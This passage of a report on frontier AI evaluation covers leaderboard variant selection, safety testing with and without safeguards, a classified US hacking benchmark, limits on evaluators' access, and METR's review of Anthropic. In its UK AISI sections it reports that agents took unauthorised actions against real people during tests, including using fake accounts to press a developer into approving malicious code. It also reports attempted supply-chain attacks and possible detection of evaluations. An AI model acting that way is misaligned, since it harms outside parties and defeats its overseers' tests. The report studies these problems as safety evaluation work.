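The size of this effect is disputed. One part of the paper reports that testing 10 variants raised the best score by about 100 points in a simulation, while another part gives about 50 points for 20 variants. LMArena replies that these figures depend on how much the variants are assumed to differ. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says this gain fades as new votes arrive. An 11-point gain raises the chance of winning by less than two percentage points.

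Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena responds that the two error ranges overlap, so the difference is ordinary chance. The scores don't show that anything is wrong with the voting, but a developer that can pick the higher of two chance results still gains. Two different variants of a larger model scored 38 points apart, and LMArena argues that a benchmark should help a developer find its better model.

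LMArena also says that any developer may test several variants, and that its policy on unreleased models has been public since March 2024. If a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, LMArena promised to mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes arrive. In a safety test, the same kind of selection could work in the opposite direction, because a developer might prefer to publish the run in which its model looked least dangerous.

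### With and without safeguards

The ideal experiment on safeguards would give a model the same dangerous questions before and after its developer added the safeguards. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues from the research organisation FAR.AI had only the public versions of four leading models, so they needed a proxy for this comparison.

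The team measured capability with roughly 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions from WMDP. The questions are mild enough that the public models almost never refused them, so the score gives a lower bound on what each model would know without safeguards. To measure refusals, the team had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a safety filter classed as unsafe. Another AI system judged whether each model complied.

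| Model | Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

GPT-4o and o1 had about the same accuracy, but GPT-4o complied far more often. Someone who saw only the accuracy scores would have missed this difference. With 39 requests, the gap between GPT-4o and the other three models is too large to be chance, but there is too little data to rank those three.

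The team's policy conclusions depend on its accuracy cut-offs. If 60% accuracy is too dangerous, GPT-4o needs stronger safeguards before any release, but if 80% is acceptable, all four models might be safe to release. The team's summary, *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), calls these cut-offs arbitrary.

This study doesn't separate the effects of access and method, because the two columns come from different questions, formats and graders, and both describe the public version of each model. It also doesn't measure how much safeguards changed any of the four models. An additional experiment on Llama 3, whose weights are public, supports the proxy. When the team trained versions of the model to stop refusing, refusals became much less common and accuracy on the multiple-choice questions stayed about the same.

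The proxy may no longer work for some newer models. It relies on the public version answering nearly every multiple-choice question, but Claude Fable 5 refused many graduate-level science questions. An outsider would now need the pre-mitigation model to make a measurement that didn't require it in 2025. SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra were closer to the ideal experiment, because only the safeguards changed.

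Bowen and colleagues found that companies rarely reported results for versions both with and without safeguards, and that labels could mislead. Meta described some Llama tests as "without guardrails", yet the models still refused requests. One argument against always testing both versions is that a safety case needs only one sound basis. If a model can't help with a weapon, it may not matter whether it refuses to. Bowen and colleagues reply that refusal tests still show whether the safeguards would work on a more capable successor. That is a good reason to run them, though checking the current model is more urgent. Another objection is that if a company creates a version without safeguards, someone could steal it.

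### How large the effects are

| What changed | Effect | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Answer format of the virology test | o1 fell by 24 points and o3 by 15 | Mostly method |
| Copies of MATH in training, from 10 to about 100 | From almost no correct answers to nearly the maximum | Exposure to test items |
| Public instead of private tasks in MCP-Atlas | −0.8 to +9.6 points | Unclear |
| Problems OpenAI has instead of held-out ones, GPT-5.4 Pro | −30 points on Tier 4; +10 on Tiers 1–3, for solutions | Access, difficulty or chance |
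| Arena data in training, from 0% to 70% | +26 points in the share of wins | Developer's access to data |
| Correction of FrontierMath, GPT-5.5 on Tier 4 | About +37 points | Mostly faulty items |
| Correction of the MATH scoring software | +30 points for the reference solutions | Method |

Percentage points can mislead because a gain from 50% to 60% is easier than one from 89% to 99%. In logits, the change of format lowered o1's score by about 1.0, the Arena data added about 1.2, and the FrontierMath correction added about 1.6. These tests are unrelated, so the figures can't be used to rank the causes. But they suggest that differences in method and faulty questions can change a score about as much as unequal access to data. Giving every evaluator the same questions would not fix those problems.

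Most of the controlled experiments used small models or models that are now old. The 2026 comparisons cover recent models, but none tests dangerous capabilities. SecureBio could help fill this gap by publishing, for each company, the difference between scores on its shared virology questions and scores on its holdout set. This wouldn't reveal any of the questions.

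## Classified testing in the United States

All the comparisons so far relied on published scores. In June 2026 the US government ordered a new test of hacking ability without requiring anyone to publish the questions, the cut-off or the results.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June. Most of it is about defending government computers and other important systems, but Section 3 concerns AI models. That section gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to create "a classified benchmarking process" for advanced hacking capabilities and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has only a consulting role.

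The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting other officials. The wording leaves it slightly unclear whether the director sets the threshold or decides which models reach it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets it as both, objects that the same official would set the standard and judge models by it, and proposes bringing in outside assessors.

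The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered. It can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and help choose those partners. The order counts the 30 days back from the release to partners, so the public may get the model considerably later, although some press accounts describe the period as a preview before public release. An earlier version of the order set the period at 90 days. According to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, the White House adviser David Sacks welcomed the change because companies could now take part without delaying new models.

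The order states that it doesn't authorise a mandatory licence. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, objected in Breaking Defense that a developer can decline to join the programme but can't refuse the label. His objection is fair for models already on sale, which the NSA can test as any customer could, but the NSA would need the developer's help to test an unreleased model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline, if officials draw the criteria too narrowly, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks.

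Officials may share assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate". A university group could therefore receive one, but it has no right to.

In early August the White House announced that the framework was complete. The Next Web reported that the benchmarks and the threshold were classified. The framework itself was unclassified, but the White House did not publish it. An official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had seen a draft and commented on it.

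### What CAISI stopped publishing

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while they implemented the order. The instruction came amid concern that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies. The story relies on unnamed sources. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays the details, quotes a White House statement that neither confirms nor denies the story.

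On 30 June Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked Cairncross and the White House science adviser to let CAISI publish again "to the extent possible". His letter appears in his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). Budd supported the NSA's role in protecting critical systems, but argued that open findings help later researchers and that CAISI's work on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products.

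CAISI published again less than six weeks after the reported instruction. It finished an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 8 July and released it on 17 July, according to CAISI (2026). On 23 July it released a joint assessment with UK AISI of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It released an assessment of GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, on 17 September, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

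Every model assessment that NIST lists since June is of a Chinese model. CAISI's published evaluations followed the same pattern before June, covering DeepSeek's models and Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model. NIST's list also includes a joint pre-release test with the British institute, but that dates from when the centre was the US AI Safety Institute. The instruction may have prevented CAISI from publishing some reports on American models, but CAISI had not been publishing such reports regularly before then.

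The public could already see little of CAISI's work on American models. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July that recent model reports from OpenAI and Anthropic listed several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. In May, the Commerce Department had removed from its website a description of CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

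One practical reason for the difference is that CAISI can download a Chinese open-weight model and run it on its own servers without anyone's permission. Policy is another reason. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration told CAISI to publish, as appropriate, evaluations of whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party positions or censor answers. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House's China committee, complained that CAISI had stopped publishing these evaluations. The GLM-5.2 report is consistent with his complaint, since it covers general ability, hacking, agent security and safeguards, but has no section on propaganda or censorship.

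### American scores in a Chinese model's report

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares the model with three named American models on nine capability tests, two of them on hacking. In ExploitBench, a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in V8, part of the Chrome browser, into working attacks, and earns credit for each stage it reaches. CTF-Archive is a set of difficult hacking puzzles.

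| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |

CAISI ran the American models with their system-level safeguards off, which ordinary customers can't do, but left in place any refusals the developers had trained into the models. A report on a Chinese model thus gave the public a government measurement of the American models' hacking ability that most outsiders could not have made.

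*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the next report, gave less detail, and its text presents the American results only as averages. On a simulated attack on a company network, for example, "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" reached 28.5 of 32 steps on average, against 17 for Kimi K3. Readers can't tell from such an average whether one American model is much more dangerous than the others.

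Publishing both reports also let outsiders see a small discrepancy, which they would have missed if CAISI had withheld either one. The joint report gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on ExploitBench. CAISI's own report, published six days earlier, gave 21.4%, with a margin of 0.9 points. If that margin is a standard error and the newer score is equally precise, the gap is about two standard errors of the difference, near the limit of what chance would usually produce. Different settings could also explain it.

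CAISI has also continued to publish on testing methods. In November 2026 it released NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a notice requesting public comments on a draft guide to measuring how much AI improves what people can do. Outsiders can now comment on how the government should test models, but they know very little about how American models performed in its tests.

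### Earlier classified tests

The NSA's assignment had a precedent in President Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum on AI. Biden directed the agency to build a capacity for classified tests of models' hacking ability, and the Energy Department to prepare classified and unclassified tests of nuclear and radiological risk.

A month later the US AI Safety Institute announced a taskforce called TRAINS, short for Testing Risks of AI for National Security. The institute chaired it, and the members came from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the National Institutes of Health. They were to write new tests and assess risks together in areas including nuclear, chemical and biological security, hacking and conventional military capabilities. The announcement named the agencies and subjects but included no results.

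Knowledge of nuclear weapons is unusually hard for a developer to test alone because US law treats much information about weapon design as classified from the moment someone produces it. A company therefore can't simply hire experts to write an answer key. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 reports that the company ran no nuclear weapons evaluations of its own and relied on the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency responsible for the weapons. Anthropic did not publish the results. The agency gave it only high-level metrics and guidance, so even Anthropic couldn't study the questions its model had answered correctly.

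In August 2025 Anthropic publicly described a safeguard that came out of this work, a classifier developed with the agency to separate worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. It was right 96% of the time in preliminary tests. That figure measures how well the classifier recognises dangerous conversations, not what the model could contribute to them.

### For and against classification

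An adversary who read the government's hacking test could learn which attacks the government knows how to detect, and might infer from the gaps which ones it doesn't. Merve Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that classification is meant to prevent this but argues against how the order uses it. A publishable test would probably also be less realistic, because its designers couldn't use intelligence about real attackers.

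These are good reasons to hide the questions but weaker reasons to hide the threshold. A developer that knew the exact cut-off could try to keep a model just below it, or make the model look less capable than it is. But only developers could adjust a model in this way, and officials may share assessments with them, so keeping the threshold from the public does not stop them.

Hiding results keeps attackers from learning which model to use. But the government's own practice is hard to reconcile with strict secrecy, since CAISI named three American models and published their hacking scores six weeks after the order. A classified test may reveal something ExploitBench doesn't, such as skill against a particular kind of military system. That would justify withholding the detailed results, but not obviously the fact that the NSA had designated a model as covered.

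Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, objects that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes. She adds that small companies, academics and journalists can't find out what the threshold is, how officials chose it or whether they apply it consistently. Even a developer's own staff may not learn the result if they lack clearance. She also doubts that foreign governments would trust the NSA to certify AI systems for their use.

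Congress's intelligence committees can examine classified programmes without a special clause in the order, so some oversight of the test is possible, but that doesn't help the researchers and companies Hickok mentions. Her concern about consistency seems especially strong. If officials favoured one developer over another, a rival could not show it without knowing the threshold and both developers' results. She points out that the administration was already in a public dispute with Anthropic.

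Hickok compares the order with drug approval, vehicle safety and environmental permits, where the government publishes criteria or keeps records that courts and experts can later review. The comparison works well for the threshold, because a regulator can state what a product must achieve without revealing how to cause harm, but less well for the test questions, some of which may amount to instructions for an attack.

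### Secret questions, thresholds and results

The word "classified" covers three kinds of secrecy here, and each blocks a different check.

| What is secret | What outsiders can't check | What they can still do |
|---|---|---|
| The questions | Whether the questions and answers are sound, and whether a second run gives the same score | Compare models that the same body tested, and see whether its conclusion follows from the scores |
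| The threshold | Whether the conclusion follows from the score, and whether every model faced the same rule | Rerun the test and compare scores |
| The results | Whether the evaluator found something bad, and whether its result conflicts with anyone else's | Run the test themselves and apply the threshold |

CAISI publishes results from its PortBench test but not the tasks, which ask a model to rewrite command-line programs in another programming language. Z.ai had described GLM-5.2's coding ability as roughly between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. CAISI also reported that GLM-5.2 was significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test. Outsiders can't rerun PortBench, but they can see that the developer and the government disagree, on what kind of task, and by roughly how much.

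If the threshold is secret, outsiders could have every question and score and still not know why the NSA designated one model and not another. They could detect an inconsistency only if the NSA designated a model with a lower score but not one with a higher score, and even then officials might have had other evidence.

If only a test's results are secret, outsiders who have the questions and a threshold could in principle repeat it. The questions in the nuclear tests are also secret, so outsiders cannot repeat those tests. Most people cannot repeat the NSA's test either, because they have neither the questions nor the threshold, and the order gives them no right to the results.

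Each kind of secrecy has a partial remedy. If the questions are secret, a second cleared team can check the answer key. If the threshold is secret, officials can describe in ordinary language what a covered model can do. If the results are secret, officials can publish the designation and its date while withholding the score.

### What "below the threshold" would mean

Suppose a developer announces that its new model is below the NSA's threshold. How much this should reassure a reader depends on how often a dangerous model would fall below it, and the reader can't know that. Let d be the probability, before the announcement, that the model could seriously help an attacker. Let m be the share of such models that fall below the threshold, and c the share of harmless models that do. Then:

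probability that a model below the threshold is dangerous = d × m / (d × m + (1 − d) × c)

A reader might initially think a model has a 30% chance of being dangerous, then learn from an announcement that it fell below the threshold. If the threshold is strict, perhaps only 10% of dangerous models fall below it, along with 95% of harmless ones, and the reader's estimate should drop to about 4%. If the threshold is lenient, so that 80% of dangerous models and 99% of harmless ones fall below it, the estimate should drop only to about 26%. A reader who considers the two equally likely should end up at about 17%. Publishing the threshold in a form that people could interpret would let this reader know whether to use 4% or 26%.

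Knowing which side of the threshold older models fell on would also help. For example, if the NSA had designated Claude Mythos Preview but not Claude Opus 4.8, and the classified test ranked models as ExploitBench does, the threshold would correspond to an ExploitBench score between 38% and 57%. A new model scoring 25% would then almost certainly fall below it, and the developer's announcement would add little.

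Nobody could predict GPT-5.5's designation from its public scores without knowing which kind of skill the NSA's questions emphasise. On ExploitBench it is only slightly ahead of Opus 4.8 and far behind Mythos Preview, so it would probably fall near the lower end of the range. On CTF-Archive it scores higher than both.

Each published designation narrows the range of possibilities for adversaries as well as researchers. The NSA therefore has some reason to be careful with designations, though they reveal far less than the questions would.

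The absence of a designation is even less informative than an announcement that a model is below the threshold. The NSA may have found the model below the threshold, found that it met the threshold but kept the result private, or never tested it. Because the system is voluntary, the developer with the most to hide could be one whose model was never tested.

An outsider would also need to know which version the NSA tested. CAISI states in its reports which safeguards were off, so a reader can judge whether refusals lowered a score. A designation alone doesn't include this information. If a developer's model was below the threshold in August and its successor was above it in November, the new model might be more capable, or the NSA might have removed more safeguards, added harder questions or lowered the threshold. The benchmark in the order also covers only hacking, so a model below the threshold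 could still be dangerous in biology.

The government could make the claim much more useful without releasing any questions by running the classified test on an older model with public weights, such as GLM-5.2, and publishing roughly how far above that model the threshold lies. CAISI already reports capability on a scale where a 400-point difference means ten times the odds of solving a task. If the government said the threshold was about 400 points above GLM-5.2, any group with its own hacking test and a copy of GLM-5.2 could estimate where a new model stands relative to the threshold. The estimate would be rough because the group's questions would differ from the NSA's. An adversary could make the same estimate, but it would learn little about which models to use beyond what CAISI has already published.

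## Unequal access to models and internal records

Anyone who wants to test an unreleased closed model, even a government with its own secret test questions, needs the developer's cooperation. The developer decides which version evaluators can use, what they learn about the model and how long they have to test it. These terms differ widely and affect what a published result can show.

### Three kinds of access

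*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common way to describe the terms of evaluators' access. It separates what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them, and how much time they get.

An evaluator with black-box access can send prompts and read the outputs. Even this can be much more than a customer gets, because it may include the pre-mitigation model, the model's written reasoning, and the option to switch off the filters that screen prompts and answers. An evaluator with grey-box access also has limited access to the model's internals, and may be able to train the model further on their own data or see the probability it assigned to each possible next word. An evaluator with white-box access can read and change the model's internal states and train it towards any goal.

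Seeing the probabilities makes some measurements far more precise. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of picking the right option on a multiple-choice question. An evaluator with black-box access has to estimate this by asking repeatedly, and after ten attempts the standard error is about 14 percentage points. If the model answers without reasoning first, an evaluator who can see the probabilities needs to ask only once. Further training also helps, by bringing out abilities that prompts alone don't reach.

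The information covers training data, the setup in which people will use the model, the developer's own tests, and safeguards. The least a developer can offer about its own tests is an assurance. OpenAI, for example, once told METR that METR's findings didn't contradict the company's internal results. A fuller disclosure describes the methods and sample sizes, and the fullest includes complete reports and transcripts.

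Charnock and colleagues combine these elements into three access levels, which they match to the EU's code of practice. Developers who sign the code are expected to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. "Appropriate" may mean best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative, but the code doesn't define what access any of these would involve.

| Level | Model access | Information | Time | Standard in the EU code |
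|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including pre-mitigation versions and written reasoning | Mostly basic, with more detail on safeguards | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
| AL2 | Adds further training and word probabilities | Adds the methods of the developer's own tests | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
| AL3 | White-box | Adds full test reports, transcripts and details of the training data | More than 20 business days | More innovative |

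The 20-day figure comes from the code, which describes it as enough for most evaluations. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so even the lowest level calls for more time than some evaluators have had. Charnock and colleagues found no case of an outsider piloting white-box access on a closed model, but they think AL2 is clearly feasible for developers. They acknowledge that they had only public information about current practice, and that others may interpret the code differently.

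The levels are useful for setting a minimum, but they describe a particular evaluation less well because an evaluator can have extensive access of one kind and very little of another. One kind usually can't replace another. For example, white-box access might reveal a hidden backdoor that doesn't show up in complete records of the training data. A model report would help readers more by describing all three kinds of access than by giving a single level.

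### What evaluators received

For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR had 10 business days with an interface that showed the model's reasoning (METR, 2026). Anthropic also gave METR scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR had more information about the developer's own tests than AL1 requires, but only half the required time.

METR relied mainly on this information and on what it knew about earlier models, and ran only a few tests itself. In its system card, Anthropic reports that METR's testing was consistent with the company's own assessment of the model's ability to do AI research. This agreement is weaker support than it sounds, because METR took much of its evidence from Anthropic. If Anthropic's scores understated the model's ability, both assessments could be too low.

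Government institutes have sometimes had deeper access. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic gave UK AISI and CAISI several versions of their safety filters and details of how the filters worked and where they were weak. Yet UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. SecureBio, an independent organisation, had access to GPT-6.2 Astra with several sets of safeguards.

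### The dispute over British access

Leading developers have let UK AISI test models before release, but only voluntarily. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first giving the institute access. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this had never happened before with an Anthropic model.

On 24 September Politico reported a likely explanation: the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. According to Stan (2026), *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. A senior American official said the administration wanted to make sure US systems were secure before developers shared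 them with partners.

Anthropic appears to have complied. It said Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations and that it was working with the government to expand access. On 22 September it also released Claude Opus 5.5. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counts Opus 5.5 as the second model Anthropic withheld from the institute, though Anthropic had not confirmed this.

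What OpenAI did is less clear. It released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September and declined to comment on the request. On 28 September, UK AISI published a test of another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra. In simulations, Astra attempted unauthorised supply-chain attacks (planting malicious code in software that others rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. The institute therefore had access to Astra while the request was in force, but the published test doesn't show whether it had access before release, or whether it got Sol and Luna early.

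The administration then reversed its position, the Telegraph reported on 11 October. According to Reuters' account in the Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), American developers can again share models with the institute before release. The reversal doesn't require them to do so.

Some accounts say the interruption lasted 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. For Mythos 5.1, at least 40 days passed between the model's release and the reversal.

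This was purely a difference in access, since the institute had the staff and the tests. It also affected what the public could learn, because the US government could still test the models but has published little about American ones, whereas UK AISI regularly publishes its results. A short delay may be reasonable if a model could find serious flaws in government systems. But if a developer releases the model during the delay, the institute's findings come too late to influence the release.

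### The December test

On 1 December, UK AISI published results for two OpenAI models on Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range (a simulated computer network for testing attacks). The range has strong security controls and no planted way in. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models compromised the network in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show the models' capabilities rather than what an ordinary user could get from them.

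*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. By the Wilson method, this result is compatible with a true success rate of about 76% to 100%. That leaves little doubt that the model is far ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on this range, but the test can't show which of the two Astra models is better.

It also can't show whether OpenAI's models are ahead of Anthropic's or Google's, because the institute has yet to publish results for other developers' models. When the institute tests those models, it will have to decide whether to correct a setup error that gave the OpenAI models extra starting access. Correcting it would make the task harder for the later models, but the institute could rerun GPT-6.2 Astra on the corrected range to make the results comparable.

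### Test conditions after the August incident

The Zero Energy results also came after UK AISI changed how it runs its riskiest tests. The institute used to give AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, access to the open internet with some safety filters off. OpenAI explains that this let the agents find their own tools, as a real attacker would.

On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving the institute's systems. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, covers 122 runs of one hacking challenge with several models. In 10 of them, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how one model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

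AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) lists three changes: tighter controls on internet access, monitoring during tests, and a review of how the institute designs its tests and their environments. AISI was then able to resume most testing.

Earlier and later results may still be comparable, depending on what they measure. Restricting internet access should make little difference to the score on a task that never required it, but if agents previously downloaded tools or looked up known flaws online, the same model may now do worse. A later model that scores the same as an earlier one could then be more capable, because it did as well with less help.

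Results about behaviour are harder to compare. The institute found unauthorised action in 8% of the 122 runs, but an agent on a network with no way out can't attack real people. A rate of zero under the new conditions would therefore show that the controls work, but it wouldn't show that the model has become safer. The 8% figure also combines several models on one challenge, so it doesn't describe any particular model.

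According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and UK AISI both found Claude Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested, but they disagreed about why newer models behaved better. Training may have improved, or the newer models may have been able to tell they were being evaluated. Tighter controls could make the disagreement harder to settle, because a simulated internet may be easier to recognise as a test than the real one.

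Besides the internet controls, differences in run counts and token limits also make the institute's results harder to compare. In its earlier evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, UK AISI averaged 10 runs for older models and five for newer ones on one set of tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. On harder tasks it allowed 50 million. It has since found that raising the token limits changes both the measured capability and the field's apparent rate of progress.

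Developers have changed their testing conditions too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes better containment and new practices for outside evaluators, after Claude models reached real systems from a misconfigured test environment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, describes moving the company's training and testing of frontier models into offline environments. Comparing hacking results from before and after summer 2026 therefore needs care, whoever ran the tests.

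These are all differences in method that would remain even if other evaluators had more access. To measure the effect of the new controls, an evaluator could run one older model on the same tasks twice, once with the old internet access in a securely monitored setting and once with the new controls. If the old setup is too dangerous to repeat, the evaluator could use a recorded copy of the sites agents visited most. This would be imperfect, but it would show whether the change affects scores by two points or by 20.

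### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had much deeper access for a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. The team held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power for training, staff numbers and the company's use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

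Some of these records fit none of Charnock and colleagues' four categories of information, because the categories describe a model and METR was studying a company. Even unlimited access to a model through an interface wouldn't reveal how many people worked on it.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR based this estimate partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

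When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' capabilities, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but considered this very uncertain.

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report states that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could accelerate other developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted information and whether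 its findings depended on that information. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) shows how much a private report can add by comparing Anthropic's public risk report from August with the private version that METR read. In the public report, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the overall factor could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

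The public sentence made a close judgment sound fairly clear, though it wasn't false. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but also thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### What a conclusion is worth without its evidence

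Readers of METR's assessment have to take METR's word for some of what it concludes. How much they should trust those conclusions depends on whether METR could judge the evidence well and whether it would have published an unwelcome answer.

METR has shown some willingness to criticize Anthropic, which gave it access. It disagreed with the company about the threshold and disclosed the scale of the redactions. This criticism is more convincing than praise would have been, because METR had little to gain from it.

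The redactions weaken some conclusions more than others. The published figures from Anthropic's index, 1.9 with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, are close to METR's overall judgement of about two, so a reader could reach much the same estimate of speed without the hidden evidence. Outsiders can't recalculate the index figures, though, because most of the tests behind them are internal. The conclusion that risk is low depends much more on trust, because METR found the redacted evidence most informative there.

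Ambiguous evidence also makes testimony less valuable. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were quite uncertain about it. A second evaluator adds little to an honest first one when a document has an obvious meaning, but might reach a different conclusion when the records are ambiguous. Anthropic could let a second evaluator read the records without publishing anything that would help a competitor.

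Selective redaction can mislead readers even when the company doesn't interfere with the conclusion, because the company could remove only the evidence against its position. METR's table offers some protection by showing which subjects are missing, but it doesn't show how strong the missing evidence was.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggests that a naive extrapolation could put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, less than a year away. He acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear. This caveat deserves a lot of weight because METR's own range is wide, and an acceleration of 1.3 would lead to a very different future than an acceleration of 3. The evidence that might narrow the range is largely hidden.

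The assessment also can't show whether Anthropic is accelerating faster than its rivals, because that would require seeing the same kinds of records at another company.

### Models for selected partners

Some models are never released to the general public. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos was too dangerous to release publicly because it was so good at finding serious software flaws, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Claude Mythos 5.1 is also open only to individuals and organisations that Anthropic has vetted. Everyone else gets Claude Fable 5.1, the version with stricter safeguards.

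No rule excludes academics, and a university group could in principle pass the vetting. But the initial limit to US organisations excluded universities in other countries. According to Stan, Bloomberg also reported that the US government had earlier blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. Such a rule would affect American universities too, since many of their researchers are foreign nationals.

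Academics who can't get access to Mythos 5.1 have to use Fable 5.1, which refuses some requests, including some that Anthropic acknowledges are harmless. Academics could at least use the released version of most earlier models, which was the version everyone was discussing, but they can never reproduce the developer's results on a partner-only model.

A few weeks of access isn't enough to reproduce a result. Charnock and colleagues point out that an independent group needs continued access to the same model after a newer one replaces it. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 within three months of Mythos 5.1. An academic who spent those months getting approval and writing new questions could finish just as the developer released the next model.

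### Why developers limit access

Developers have several reasons to be careful about giving evaluators access. An evaluator with a pre-mitigation model could misuse it, and notes on how to get past the safeguards would help an attacker if they leaked. Word probabilities can reveal details of a model's design, such as its size. An evaluator who works for several companies might unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. Supervising outsiders takes staff time, often just before a release, when the company has little to spare.

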